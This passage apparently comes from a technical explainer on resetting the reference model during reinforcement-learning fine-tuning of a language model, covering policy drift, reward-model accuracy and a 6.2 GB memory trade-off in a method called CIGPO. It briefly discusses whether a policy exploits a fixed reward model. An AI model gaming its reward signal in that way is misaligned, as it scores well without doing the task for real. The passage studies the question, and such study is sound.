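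Resets let the policy move further from its starting point, but that alone doesn't explain the gains, because weakening the penalty instead did not match them. The paper's explanation is that long training between resets leads the policy to solutions where small changes in its weights matter less. In the summarization test, the reward model was also more accurate on the summaries that such policies wrote.

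These experiments show that a policy can sometimes move far from its starting point without exploiting a fixed reward model. The reward model stayed the same throughout, so they don't show what happens when the scorer changes. Resets could make a frozen scorer outdated sooner by letting the policy change more.

*CIGPO* saves 6.2 GB by using the same model as the scorer and as the reference for the penalty. A designer who wanted to reset the reference model while keeping the reward constant would need a separate copy for scoring, which would use that 6.2 GB again.
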